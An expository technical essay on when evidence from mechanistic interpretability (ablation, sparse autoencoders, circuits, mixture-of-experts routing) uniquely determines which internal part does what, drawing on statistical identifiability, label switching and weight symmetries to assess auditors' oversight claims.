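# When Internal Module Assignments in Neural Networks Are Identifiable Enough to Support Oversight Claims

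## What it means for an internal assignment to be determined by the evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network carry which information, and how the parts together produce an output. Much of its practical interest lies in oversight. A network's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions its developers wrote line by line, so anyone who wants to know whether a system is safe has reason to look inside. People often describe what they find there by assigning a job to a part, as in "Expert 17 handles medical questions", where an expert is one of many sub-networks inside certain large language models. An auditor who accepts that sentence may then make an oversight claim, meaning a conclusion that someone would act on. For example, the auditor might conclude that switching expert 17 off will stop the system from giving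 medical advice, or that a monitor on expert 17 will catch every medical question.

Several different facts could make the sentence about expert 17 true. The network might send most medical text through the expert, or it might send medical text there and little else. Removing the expert might make medical answers worse, or it might do so when no other removal would have the same effect. An expert can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest. For example, an expert that processes Latin and Greek word stems would receive nearly all medical text, but also a good deal of botany.

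Suppose an auditor's records fit "expert 17 handles medical questions" and "experts 17 and 40 both handle them, and either would do" equally well. Any choice between the two then comes from the auditor or the auditor's software, and the model may still give medical advice after expert 17 is switched off. Statisticians would say the assignment is not identifiable, because the records don't determine which description is correct.

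### The parts and the tools

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Its weights are set during training and then stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here, a module is any internal part that someone assigns a distinct role.

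Experts are the easiest modules to pick out because the network's designers set their boundaries. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. For most other modules, the analyst has to draw the boundaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that one neuron, a single coordinate of the activations, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Instead of treating each neuron as a module, researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other shapes in the space of activations that correspond to a single concept and affect the behaviour tied to it.

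A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of directions, $D$, and approximates each activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where $z$ is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE feature. A person or another model reads the passages on which the feature is active and writes a label for it. A circuit is a larger unit, a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think produces some behaviour. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are flows of information between them.

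Researchers test such assignments by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a module or replace its activations with zero, their average, or values from a random other prompt, then observe what changes. These replacements are not equivalent. An interchange intervention is more targeted. Researchers run the network on a second input, record the module's value, and insert it into the run on the first input. If a group of neurons encodes the country under discussion, copying its values from a prompt about Rome into a prompt about Paris should change the answer to "what language do people speak there?" from French to Italian.

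### Identifiability in statistics

The classic treatment of identifiability is the econometrician Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971). Jason Blevins's notes, *Rothenberg (1971)*, summarize its definitions. A structure is a set of hypotheses that implies a single probability distribution for the data. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution. A structure is identifiable if no other structure under consideration is observationally equivalent to it.

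Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $a + b$. The pairs $(a, b) = (1, 4)$ and $(2, 3)$ both give a mean of 5, so no number of measurements can distinguish them. Rothenberg's main theorem gives a test for this problem using the information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is invertible. In the example, the matrix is a two-by-two matrix of ones, and its determinant is zero because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the distribution unchanged.

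"Locally" means that no nearby value is equivalent, though a distant one might be. If the mean is $a^2$ instead, $a = 3$ is locally identifiable, but $a = -3$ implies the same distribution, so the evidence determines $a$ except for its sign. Such a quantity is called identifiable up to a symmetry, where a symmetry is a change that leaves all the evidence the same. Renumbering the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, and the router's outputs to match, is a symmetry because the network still computes exactly what it did before, so the number in "expert 17" is only a label.

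Identifiability up to a symmetry is enough only if the symmetry leaves the quantity of interest unchanged. Suppose the evidence is unaffected when $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the same amount. The evidence then cannot determine $a$, but this does not matter if only $a + b$ is needed, since the sum stays the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) puts this in general terms. It calls the quantity that would answer the question the estimand, and the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart the equivalence class. The estimand can have the same value throughout the class even when the class has many members.

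How small the class must be depends on the use. For a yes-or-no classifier built on activations, Joshi and colleagues require only that the analyst recover the representation up to an invertible affine transformation, which keeps linearly separable groups separable. Steering a model along a concept requires recovering the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual elements.

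### From parameters to explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies Rothenberg's notion of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. In the paper, an explanation has a "what" (an algorithm) and a "where" (the part of the network that runs it). Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms or different places. Explanations are identifiable under a standard of evidence if two incompatible ones never both meet it. The restriction to the same goal and kind of simplification matters because explanations that differ in these respects can both be correct, as a chemist's and a physiologist's accounts of digestion can.

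*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the standard of evidence explicit. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions about it. An interpretability task has three ingredients:

- a distribution $\mu$ over queries $q$, such as "what would the network output on this prompt with expert 17 blanked?";
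- a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, for instance "expert $k$ handles medical questions" for each $k$;
- an error measure $D$, which scores the distance between an explanation's answer and the true one.

Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to a query and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives. The risk of an explanation is its average error:

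$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\,\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ minimises this risk, up to symmetries the analyst declared acceptable in advance. Otherwise, the analyst should report the whole set of minimisers.

Common practice already fits this scheme. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Measuring its accuracy uses only observational queries, and the candidate explanations are, for example, linear maps. The usual test for a circuit ablates everything outside the candidate circuit and compares outputs. Identifiability is a property of the task and the network together, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the role of expert 17" is identifiable without specifying the queries and the rival explanations.

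An appendix to the paper gives one of the smallest cases in which the evidence fails to determine the assignment. An input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Each of the four candidate circuits amounts to the claim that one can set every node outside it to 0 without changing the output.

| Candidate circuit | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Predicted output, $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | Predicted output, $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
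|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Actual network* | | *1* | *1* |

On ordinary inputs, three candidate circuits have zero error. A preference for small circuits leaves two, "$A$ only" and "$B$ only". No preference that treats the two nodes alike can separate these, because swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged. With $A$ forced to 1, however, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, but "$B$ only" predicts 0 whenever $X$ is 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out "$A$ only" in the same way. This leaves the two-node circuit, which the preference for small circuits had excluded.

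The example also shows how an auditor can misread a simple ablation. If the auditor blanks only $A$, the output stays correct, so $A$ looks idle. Blanking only $B$ makes $B$ look idle for the same reason. The two conclusions can't both be true, because then nothing would compute the output.

The tie-breaking follows a general rule, provided that some admissible explanation answers every query exactly. Adding queries can reduce the set of explanations that fit without error but can never enlarge it, because an explanation that answers a longer list correctly also answers every shorter list within it correctly. Enlarging $\mathcal{E}$, the set of admissible explanations, can add explanations that fit but cannot remove any. An analyst therefore cannot make an explanation unique by using fewer queries. Excluding rivals from $\mathcal{E}$ can make it unique, but the uniqueness is then an assumption.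 For example, if the auditor considers only explanations in which one expert does the work, finding the best single expert does not show whether several experts share it.

Without an exact fit, both halves of the rule can fail. Suppose explanation $e_1$ has error 0.1 and $e_2$ has error 0.3 on the first query, so $e_1$ fits better. If a second query with equal weight reverses these errors, the two explanations tie with an average error of 0.2. Enlarging the set of explanations can also break a tie, by adding a single explanation that fits better than two tied ones. Real explanations of large networks are nearly always approximate, so the rule is better as a guide to what kind of evidence to collect than as a guarantee.

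### Noise, loose standards and redundant networks

When two analyses of the same network disagree, there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The evidence may fail to determine an assignment because of estimation error. If expert 17 receives 61% of medical tokens in one sample of prompts and 54% in another, a bigger sample will settle the figure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also counts variation between seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) as estimation error, along with failure to correct for testing many hypotheses at once, which was the mistake in the salmon study its title refers to.

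Underspecification means that many explanations fit because the evidence, or the restrictions on what may count as an explanation, are too weak. More data of the same kind does not remove it. Joshi and colleagues give an example. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$, and training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - q(r(x))\|^2$. Take any invertible function $a$, apply $a^{-1}$ after the encoder and $a$ before the decoder. The two cancel, so the reconstruction error stays the same, but the internal coordinates can change meaning. If coordinate 5 meant "speech" and coordinate 9 meant "music", an equally good solution can mix speech and music across both. The usual remedy is to restrict which solutions are allowed. Sparse autoencoders do this by favouring solutions with few active entries, which rules out many such mixtures but does not guarantee that only one solution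 remains.

Overdetermination is a property of the network in which several internal pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, as with nodes $A$ and $B$ above. A richer set of interventions helps here, but restricting the admissible explanations does not help much and may exclude the right one. The paper on dead salmons associates underspecification mainly with predictive tools such as probes and SAEs, and overdetermination mainly with causal tools such as ablation and circuit discovery. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though an analysis can have both problems.

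Redundancy of this sort also occurs in trained language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small open language models two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Simba's enemy Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first-step question, to push the model to answer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were usually enough. The full group worked for 28 riddles, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked on their own. A subset counted as working if it changed which answer the model scored higher, and Yavuz did not confirm the disjoint subsets by having the model write out its answers. These results show redundancy in ways to change an answer, which is close to but not the same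 as redundancy in the pathways that normally produce it. Either way, the evidence does not support a claim that these particular neurons are the one place where the second step happens.

### Watching and intervening

Evidence usually improves most when researchers move from observation to intervention. Joshi and colleagues frame this using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder, with refusal (a model declining a harmful request) as their running example.

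The lowest rung is association. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Routing records for expert 17 are evidence of this kind. The middle rung is intervention. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses across a set of prompts, then they have a causal effect on refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since another pathway may be equally sufficient, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack.

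Counterfactual questions, at the top level, concern a particular case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a harmful request it complied with. These questions are in one respect easier to answer for networks than in medicine, because an analyst can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what else the analyst holds fixed. If later layers compensate for a missing part, the meaning of "the output without this part" depends on whether the analyst allows or blocks that compensation.

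They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will at once. In terms of the task triple, the magnet is a new query.

Researchers do not always distinguish the rungs in writing. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology, and they coded verbs such as "encodes" in their ordinary causal sense, so the figure measures loose wording rather than false findings. Such wording may still mislead an auditor who reads only a paper's summary.

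Whether a set of neurons appears to matter can also depend on what the analyst replaces their values with. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected the 12 neurons whose zeroing hurt performance most. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, those 12 neurons matter to knowledge of capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the lead did not change. The neurons held nearly the same values on every question, so zeroing them removed a steady background signal on which the answer depended, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

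### Retraining, one fixed network, and the analysis tool

People who ask whether an assignment is unique may have any of three questions in mind.

One way to test an assignment is to retrain the network with a different seed and check whether the same module does the same job in the new network. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak expectation, that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong one, that their internal representations also converge. They find the weak expectation better supported. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that comparing a single circuit from each network is ill-defined, because one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can have several circuits. The paper compares families of circuits instead.

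An assignment is identifiable in Rothenberg's sense if, with the network's weights fixed, the evidence fits only that assignment. Méloux and colleagues tested for this in networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found multiple explanations that fit equally well, differing both in what is computed and in where the network computes it.

Rerunning the analysis tool on the same network and evidence may return a different assignment if the tool's random choices or settings change. For example, training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two rather different dictionaries.

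The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A tool with no randomness, run on the two-node network above, might return "$A$ only" every time because it checks $A$ first, even though another answer fits the evidence equally well. A noisy tool can give a different answer on each run even though the task has one best answer, which more data would reveal. Retraining might move medical questions from one expert to five, even though thorough tests on either network leave no doubt about which experts handle them in that network.

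The question that matters depends on the claim. An auditor certifying one released model needs the evidence from that network to determine the assignment, but can ignore retraining because the audited weights will not change. A regulator who wants to require a monitor on "the medical expert" in every future version of the model also needs the assignment to stay the same after retraining.

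## Label switching and other symmetries of mixtures and networks

Renumbering the experts in a network does not change what the network computes. Statisticians have long dealt with the same freedom in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups when nobody recorded which observation came from which group. Suppose half of a population follows a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and the other half one with mean $2$, both with variance 1. The density of a measurement $y$ is

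$$p(y) = \tfrac12\, N(y;\mu_1, 1) + \tfrac12\, N(y;\mu_2, 1), \qquad (\mu_1,\mu_2) = (-1, 2).$$

Setting $(\mu_1,\mu_2) = (2,-1)$ swaps the two terms of the sum and leaves the density unchanged at every $y$, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings. Statisticians call this exchange label switching.

An analyst who only wants the best-fitting values can pick either setting. Having two equivalent settings causes trouble in Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and updates it on the data to get a posterior distribution. If swapping the two components leaves the prior unchanged, it also leaves the posterior unchanged. With plenty of data, the posterior has two narrow peaks of equal size, one near $(-1,2)$ and one near $(2,-1)$. The posterior means of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are then both about $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(2) = 0.5$. Neither group is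 centred at 0.5, which is the lowest point of the density between its two peaks. The posterior standard deviation of each mean stays near 1.5 however large the sample grows, which looks like uncertainty even though the data determine the pair of values precisely.

Summaries of this kind often lead to what Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, calls "nonsensical answers". Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, give an example with real data. In 1894 Karl Pearson fitted a two-component mixture to the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs, because the zoologist who supplied the measurements suspected two subspecies. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens refitted the mixture by Bayesian methods and shuffled the labels to show the effect clearly. Both components had the same posterior mean, and every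 crab had a probability close to one half of belonging to either. The posterior for each mean still had two clear peaks, which was evidence for two groups, but this evidence was lost in the averages.

A mixture of $k$ components has $k!$ equivalent labellings. Analysts usually explore the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that moves among parameter values and visits them in proportion to posterior probability. If the simulation never switches labels, its averages look sensible. Jasra and colleagues generated 100 points from four normal distributions with means $-3$, 0, 3 and 6, then ran a popular sampler for 150,000 iterations. It found all four means but visited only one of the 24 labellings. They count this as a failure, because a simulation that cannot reach known peaks in the posterior may also miss a peak that represents a different grouping of the data. Shuffling the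 labels at random would make the simulation visit all 24 labellings but would not uncover a missed grouping.

### Remedies and where they fail

The simplest remedy is to require $\mu_1 < \mu_2$ and sort every simulated draw accordingly. This works in the example above because the two means are far apart compared with the uncertainty about each. The documentation for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, lists the constraint among several "hacks".

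Sorting fails when components overlap in the quantity used to sort them. Suppose two groups have the same mean and differ only in spread. Their simulated means will differ slightly by chance, so sorting by mean puts the narrow group first in about half the draws. Each label still mixes the two groups, and sorting also biases the estimated means. If the simulated means vary normally and independently around the same value with standard deviation $s$, the smaller one will be about $1.1s$ below the larger one on average.

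Jasra and colleagues found the first of these problems in the velocities of 82 galaxies. They fitted six components and sorted them by mean, but the second and fifth components still had more than one peak each. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) describes the second problem, which is that ordering components by their share of the population biases the estimates of their other parameters. It also mentions earlier work on a three-component mixture in which different ordering constraints gave what it calls "disturbing" results.

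Relabelling algorithms look for the renumbering of each draw that makes all the draws agree best. Stephens proposed one of the best known, and Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, sets out its steps. For each draw $t$, the algorithm takes the probability $p^{(t)}_{ik}$ that observation $i$ belongs to component $k$. It averages these tables over all draws to get $q_{ik}$. Then, for each draw, it chooses the renumbering $\tau$ that minimises

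$$\sum_i \sum_k p^{(t)}_{i\tau(k)} \log \frac{p^{(t)}_{i\tau(k)}}{q_{ik}},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the draw's table is from the average. It recomputes the average from the renumbered tables and repeats until nothing improves.

With the two normal distributions above, an observation at $-1$ belongs to the group centred at $-1$ with probability 0.989. Suppose this group is labelled component 1 in 60 of 100 draws and component 2 in the other 40. The average table then gives the observation a probability of about 0.60 for component 1. For one of the 40 minority draws, the divergence is 0.85 with its current labels and 0.46 after a swap, so the algorithm swaps the labels. In the next round, the labels match across all 100 draws, and the algorithm stops.

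According to Papastamoulis, the method's practical drawback is storage. With 10,000 draws, 1,000 observations and 10 components, the analyst has to store 100 million probabilities. Other algorithms save space by matching every draw to one reference draw, but then the result depends on the reference. Ten components can be renumbered in about 3.6 million ways, but standard software can find the best one without trying them all, because the choice is an assignment problem (pairing each label with one slot at the lowest total loss).

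More fundamentally, relabelling can only resolve differences in how components are named. If a model with three components is fitted to data from two groups, some draws may split the left-hand group in two, while others split the right-hand group. Renumbering can't turn one solution into the other, but the algorithm will still return the best match available, and averages over the matched draws will describe neither solution. Jasra and colleagues call this genuine multimodality and say they meet it quite often. For the same reason, they object to reporting only the most probable set of parameter values, which would avoid label switching but also drop the competing explanations.

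The remaining option is to use only quantities that have the same value under every labelling, such as the density at a given $y$ or the probability that two particular observations come from the same group. In the example, that probability is about 2% for observations at $-1$ and $2$. As *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out, an analyst who needs only such quantities can ignore relabelling. But a question about one subspecies of crab needs a description that picks out that subspecies, such as "the one with the smaller mean ratio". If the two means are close, this description has the same problem as sorting, because it picks out different groups in different draws.

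### Symmetries of network weights

A hidden layer also adds up contributions from interchangeable parts. Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units that use the S-shaped function $\tanh$:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \tanh(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Reordering the units leaves the sum unchanged. Reversing the signs of $w_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$ together also leaves it unchanged, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and the two minus signs cancel. Three units have $3! = 6$ orderings and $2^3 = 8$ choices of sign, so 48 weight settings give the same function. For $n$ units the count is $2^n n!$, which is about $10^{188}$ when $n = 100$.

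In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved the converse, that under mild conditions no other weights in a network of that size compute the same function. The conditions exclude redundant units. No unit may have $v_i = 0$ or $w_i = 0$, and no two units may have incoming weights and biases that are equal or negatives of each other. If units 1 and 2 had identical incoming weights and biases, for example, only the sum $v_1 + v_2$ would affect the output. The theorem also assumes that the two networks being compared agree on every possible input, which an auditor cannot establish from a set of test prompts.

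Units that use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$ can be rescaled continuously, even when they are all distinct. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. For instance, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$ are the same function, but at $x=1$ the unit's activation is 2 in the first version and 6 in the second, so a rule that flags activations above 5 would flag only the second. Many recent language models use smoother functions for which this rescaling is not exact, but they often multiply the result by a second, linear signal that can be rescaled in the same way.

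Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, has more freedom still. In each attention head, a matrix $W_Q$ turns the activation vector $x_i$ of one token into a query, and a matrix $W_K$ turns the vector $x_j$ of another into a key. The score that governs how much the first token draws on the second is

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

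For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves the attention score unchanged, because $A^\top (A^{-1})^\top$ is the identity. If queries have 64 coordinates, $A$ has 4,096 free entries. A single query coordinate therefore has no meaning on its own, although the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ does.

How a model encodes the order of tokens can limit this freedom. GPT-2 adds position information to the activations before the first layer, which leaves all of this freedom intact. Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which rotate successive pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The matrix $A$ must then commute with all these rotations, or the scores between tokens at some distances would change. Only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair separately meet this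 condition, which leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 in total instead of 4,096.

The following table shows how each change affects statements an auditor might make. The last row concerns the router in a mixture-of-experts layer, which turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, $e^{s_j}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, leaving the weights unchanged.

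| Change to the weights | What it alters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber experts or neurons | The name "expert 17" | Which tokens share an expert; the effect of removing each expert |
| Reverse the signs of a $\tanh$ unit | Whether its activation is positive on medical text | Its contribution to the output |
| Rescale a ReLU unit | The size of its activation and of its weights | When it is active; its contribution to the output |
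| Insert a matrix between queries and keys | Single coordinates of queries and keys | Attention scores |
| Add the same amount to all router scores | Each expert's raw score | Differences between scores; the weight each expert gets |

The same distinctions apply to interventions. Setting a ReLU unit to zero has the same effect in every equivalent network, because rescaling leaves zero unchanged. Replacing the unit's activation with its average also has the same effect, because the average rescales with the activation. Setting the activation to 5 can have different effects in equivalent networks. Setting an expert's router score to zero is also arbitrary, because shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the routing unchanged but changes how zero compares with the other scores. Zero demotes the expert if the other scores are around 10 and promotes it if they are around $-10$. Setting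 the score to minus infinity removes the expert in both cases.

### The theorem for gated mixtures of experts

Sussmann's result has a counterpart for mixtures of experts. Theorists usually study a version in which every expert contributes to every output and each predicts a number with some noise:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(a_j + b_j\cdot x)}{\sum_{l} \exp(a_l + b_l\cdot x)}\; N\big(y;\, E(x,\beta_j),\, \sigma_j^2\big).$$

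Here $a_j + b_j\cdot x$ is the router's score for expert $j$, and $E(x,\beta_j)$ is the expert's prediction. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two such models give the same density for almost every $x$ and $y$, they have the same number of experts and, after renumbering, the same expert parameters. Their scores then differ only by a common shift, with some $t_0$ added to every $a_j$ and some $t_1$ added to every $b_j$. Fixing one expert's $a$ and $b$ at zero removes the shift. *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2023) had shown the same for experts that are linear in $x$.

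The 2026 theorem has three main assumptions, and both models must satisfy the first two:

- no two experts have the same $\beta_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$;
- the differences $b_i - b_j$ are distinct for different pairs of experts;
- two different lists of expert parameters never produce the same collection of predictions, even if the pairing between the lists may change with $x$.

For linear experts, a proof needs only the first assumption and inputs that vary continuously. Fix an input $x$. Both models then give an ordinary mixture of normal distributions in $y$, and the statistician Henry Teicher showed in 1963 that the density of such a mixture determines its weights, means and variances, up to their order. So the two models have equally many experts, and some renumbering matches their weights, means and variances at this $x$. (At a few inputs, two experts may make the same prediction and merge,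 but distinct linear experts do this too rarely to matter.)

The renumbering could differ from one input to another. But only finitely many renumberings exist, so at least one must hold over a set of inputs with positive probability. The log ratio of two router weights is

$$\log\frac{w_j(x)}{w_l(x)} = (a_j - a_l) + (b_j - b_l)\cdot x,$$

which is linear in $x$. Two linear functions that agree on a set of positive probability agree everywhere. The two models therefore have the same differences between router scores, which leaves only the common shift. The experts' predictions are linear too, so they match by the same reasoning.

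*On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2024) reaches the same conclusion without relying on the noise, using only the average prediction, when the experts are linearly independent functions. A surplus expert would then need a router weight of zero, which the softmax never gives.

### Fitting more experts than exist

These results compare models whose experts are all distinct. Fitting five experts to data generated by three allows other solutions, in which two fitted experts copy one true expert and share its weight in any proportion. This duplication does not make the predictions worse. The estimated density still approaches the true one at the usual rate, with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ observations (up to logarithmic factors), but the estimates of the duplicated experts converge much more slowly.

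| Fitted experts per true expert | Error in the slowest parameters | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| One | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Two or more, sigmoid experts | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Two, linear experts | $n^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Three, linear experts | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |

The figures for linear experts come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the one for sigmoid experts, whose predictions follow an S-shaped curve, comes from Bariletto and colleagues. Estimates for linear experts converge more slowly because a joint change in the router's slope and an expert's intercept can look like a change in the expert's own slope. The combined weight of the copies, the sum of $\exp(a_j)$ over them, still converges at the fast rate, so estimating it takes far less data than working out what each copy does.

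The error can shrink more slowly when the output is a category rather than a number. Nguyen, Akbarian and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theory for Softmax Gating Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts*, show that if one true expert's answer does not depend on the input, the error for duplicated experts can shrink more slowly than any power of $n$. They mention $1/\log n$ as a possible rate, at which halving the error requires squaring the number of observations.

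An analyst could try to avoid these problems by first estimating the right number of experts. Bariletto and colleagues tested a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity on simulated data sets of 500 observations. When the data had three groups in four dimensions, the score picked three experts in 73 to 78 of 100 trials, depending on how sharply the groups divided, and four in most of the others. That is a respectable result for small samples, but the method assumes that a right number exists. Developers of large language models set the number of experts mostly with computing costs in mind, so some surplus or duplicate experts would not be surprising.

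### Top-k routing in deep networks

Large language models use top-$k$ routing, so only $k$ experts process each token. Bariletto and colleagues leave this case to future work. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem for it in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, assuming $k$ is at least 2 but nothing about noise. The router is again determined up to renumbering and a common shift, but the assumptions are harder to meet and the conclusion about the experts is weaker.

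The theorem requires that no two experts coincide on any region of inputs. Experts built from ReLU units often violate this condition. For example, two such experts without output biases both output zero wherever all their hidden units are off. The theorem also requires the vectors $b_1-b_2$, $b_2-b_3$ and so on to be linearly independent. Even when both conditions hold, two matched experts need to agree only on the inputs that the router sends to them. They can differ arbitrarily on other inputs, because those outputs never reach the rest of the network.

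This matters for ablation. If an auditor removes expert 17, the router sends its tokens to the next-best experts, some of which may never have received such tokens before. Ordinary outputs don't determine how those experts will process them, so two layers that compute the same function in normal use could respond differently when the same expert is removed. An auditor therefore can't assume that an ablation result from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) holds for another just because the two behave the same in normal use.

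When $k=1$, there is a further symmetry, because multiplying all the router's weights and biases by the same positive number leaves the winning expert unchanged. Tran and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem. They also treat each expert as a black box, so their result ignores the reordering and rescaling of neurons inside it. Their result concerns a single layer, and no theorem about one layer's function covers changes that cancel across layers. In a deep network, an earlier layer can represent information differently while a later layer uses it differently, leaving the network's output unchanged.

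### Aligning experts across training runs

Suppose a developer trains the same architecture twice with different seeds. If both runs produce similar experts in different orders, some renumbering should bring them into line. Tran and colleagues looked for one by interpolating between the two networks. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights, they measured the loss (the training error measure) at points $t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B$ along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest excess over a straight-line average of the two end values:

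$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1} \Big[ L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - \big(tL(\theta_A) + (1-t)L(\theta_B)\big) \Big].$$

If the two runs have their experts in different orders, the midpoint averages unrelated experts, much as the posterior mean of 0.5 averaged $-1$ and $2$. A barrier near zero after renumbering the experts is evidence that the two runs found compatible solutions.

Their algorithm first computes a cost for pairing each expert in one network with each expert in the other. One version of the cost compares router weights, after subtracting the average over experts to remove the common shift. The other compares the experts' internal weights using sums over hidden neurons, which do not depend on neuron order. The algorithm then solves an assignment problem, as in the relabelling of mixture draws, and finally matches the neurons within each pair.

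The experiments used image models and GPT-2, with 2 to 16 experts per layer and both dense and sparse routing. After alignment, the team found low-loss paths in all settings, though the effect was weaker when the experts were in the last layer. For image models with four experts, they compared the order the algorithm chose with all 24 possible orders, and it ranked between second and fifth on average. On a scale where 0 is the barrier under the best order and 100 is the barrier with no alignment, the algorithm's average score was below 3.5 in every setting. A poor order could be nearly as bad as no alignment.

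These numbers are more encouraging for merging two networks than for working out which expert corresponds to which. An average rank of around three with so small a shortfall suggests that a few of the 24 orders often worked almost equally well, so a low barrier may not single out one pairing. The loss is also an average over ordinary test data, so two paired experts could differ on a rare kind of request without raising it noticeably.

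The two runs also had more in common than separately trained networks usually do. The team started from a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), replaced the feedforward part of one or more layers with new experts, and trained only those experts, using a different seed for each run. The rest of the network was identical in both runs, so the experts received inputs in a shared format. Two language models trained from scratch would lack this shared format, and their layers might contain hundreds of experts.

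### Carrying an audit to another checkpoint

Relabelling is harmless within one fixed checkpoint. If conversion software stores the experts in a new order and reorders the router's outputs to match, expert 17 may become expert 3, but every finding about it still holds under the new number. The auditor needs only a record of the renumbering or a copy of the expert's weights to search for. The same is true of renumbering the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

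When a developer trains the audited checkpoint further, the resulting checkpoint is an intermediate case. Its experts start in the same order, and ordinary training doesn't shuffle them, so expert 17 is the natural place to look for the function that expert 17 had before. That function may still have drifted, and detecting this requires a new test, because the expert keeps its number either way.

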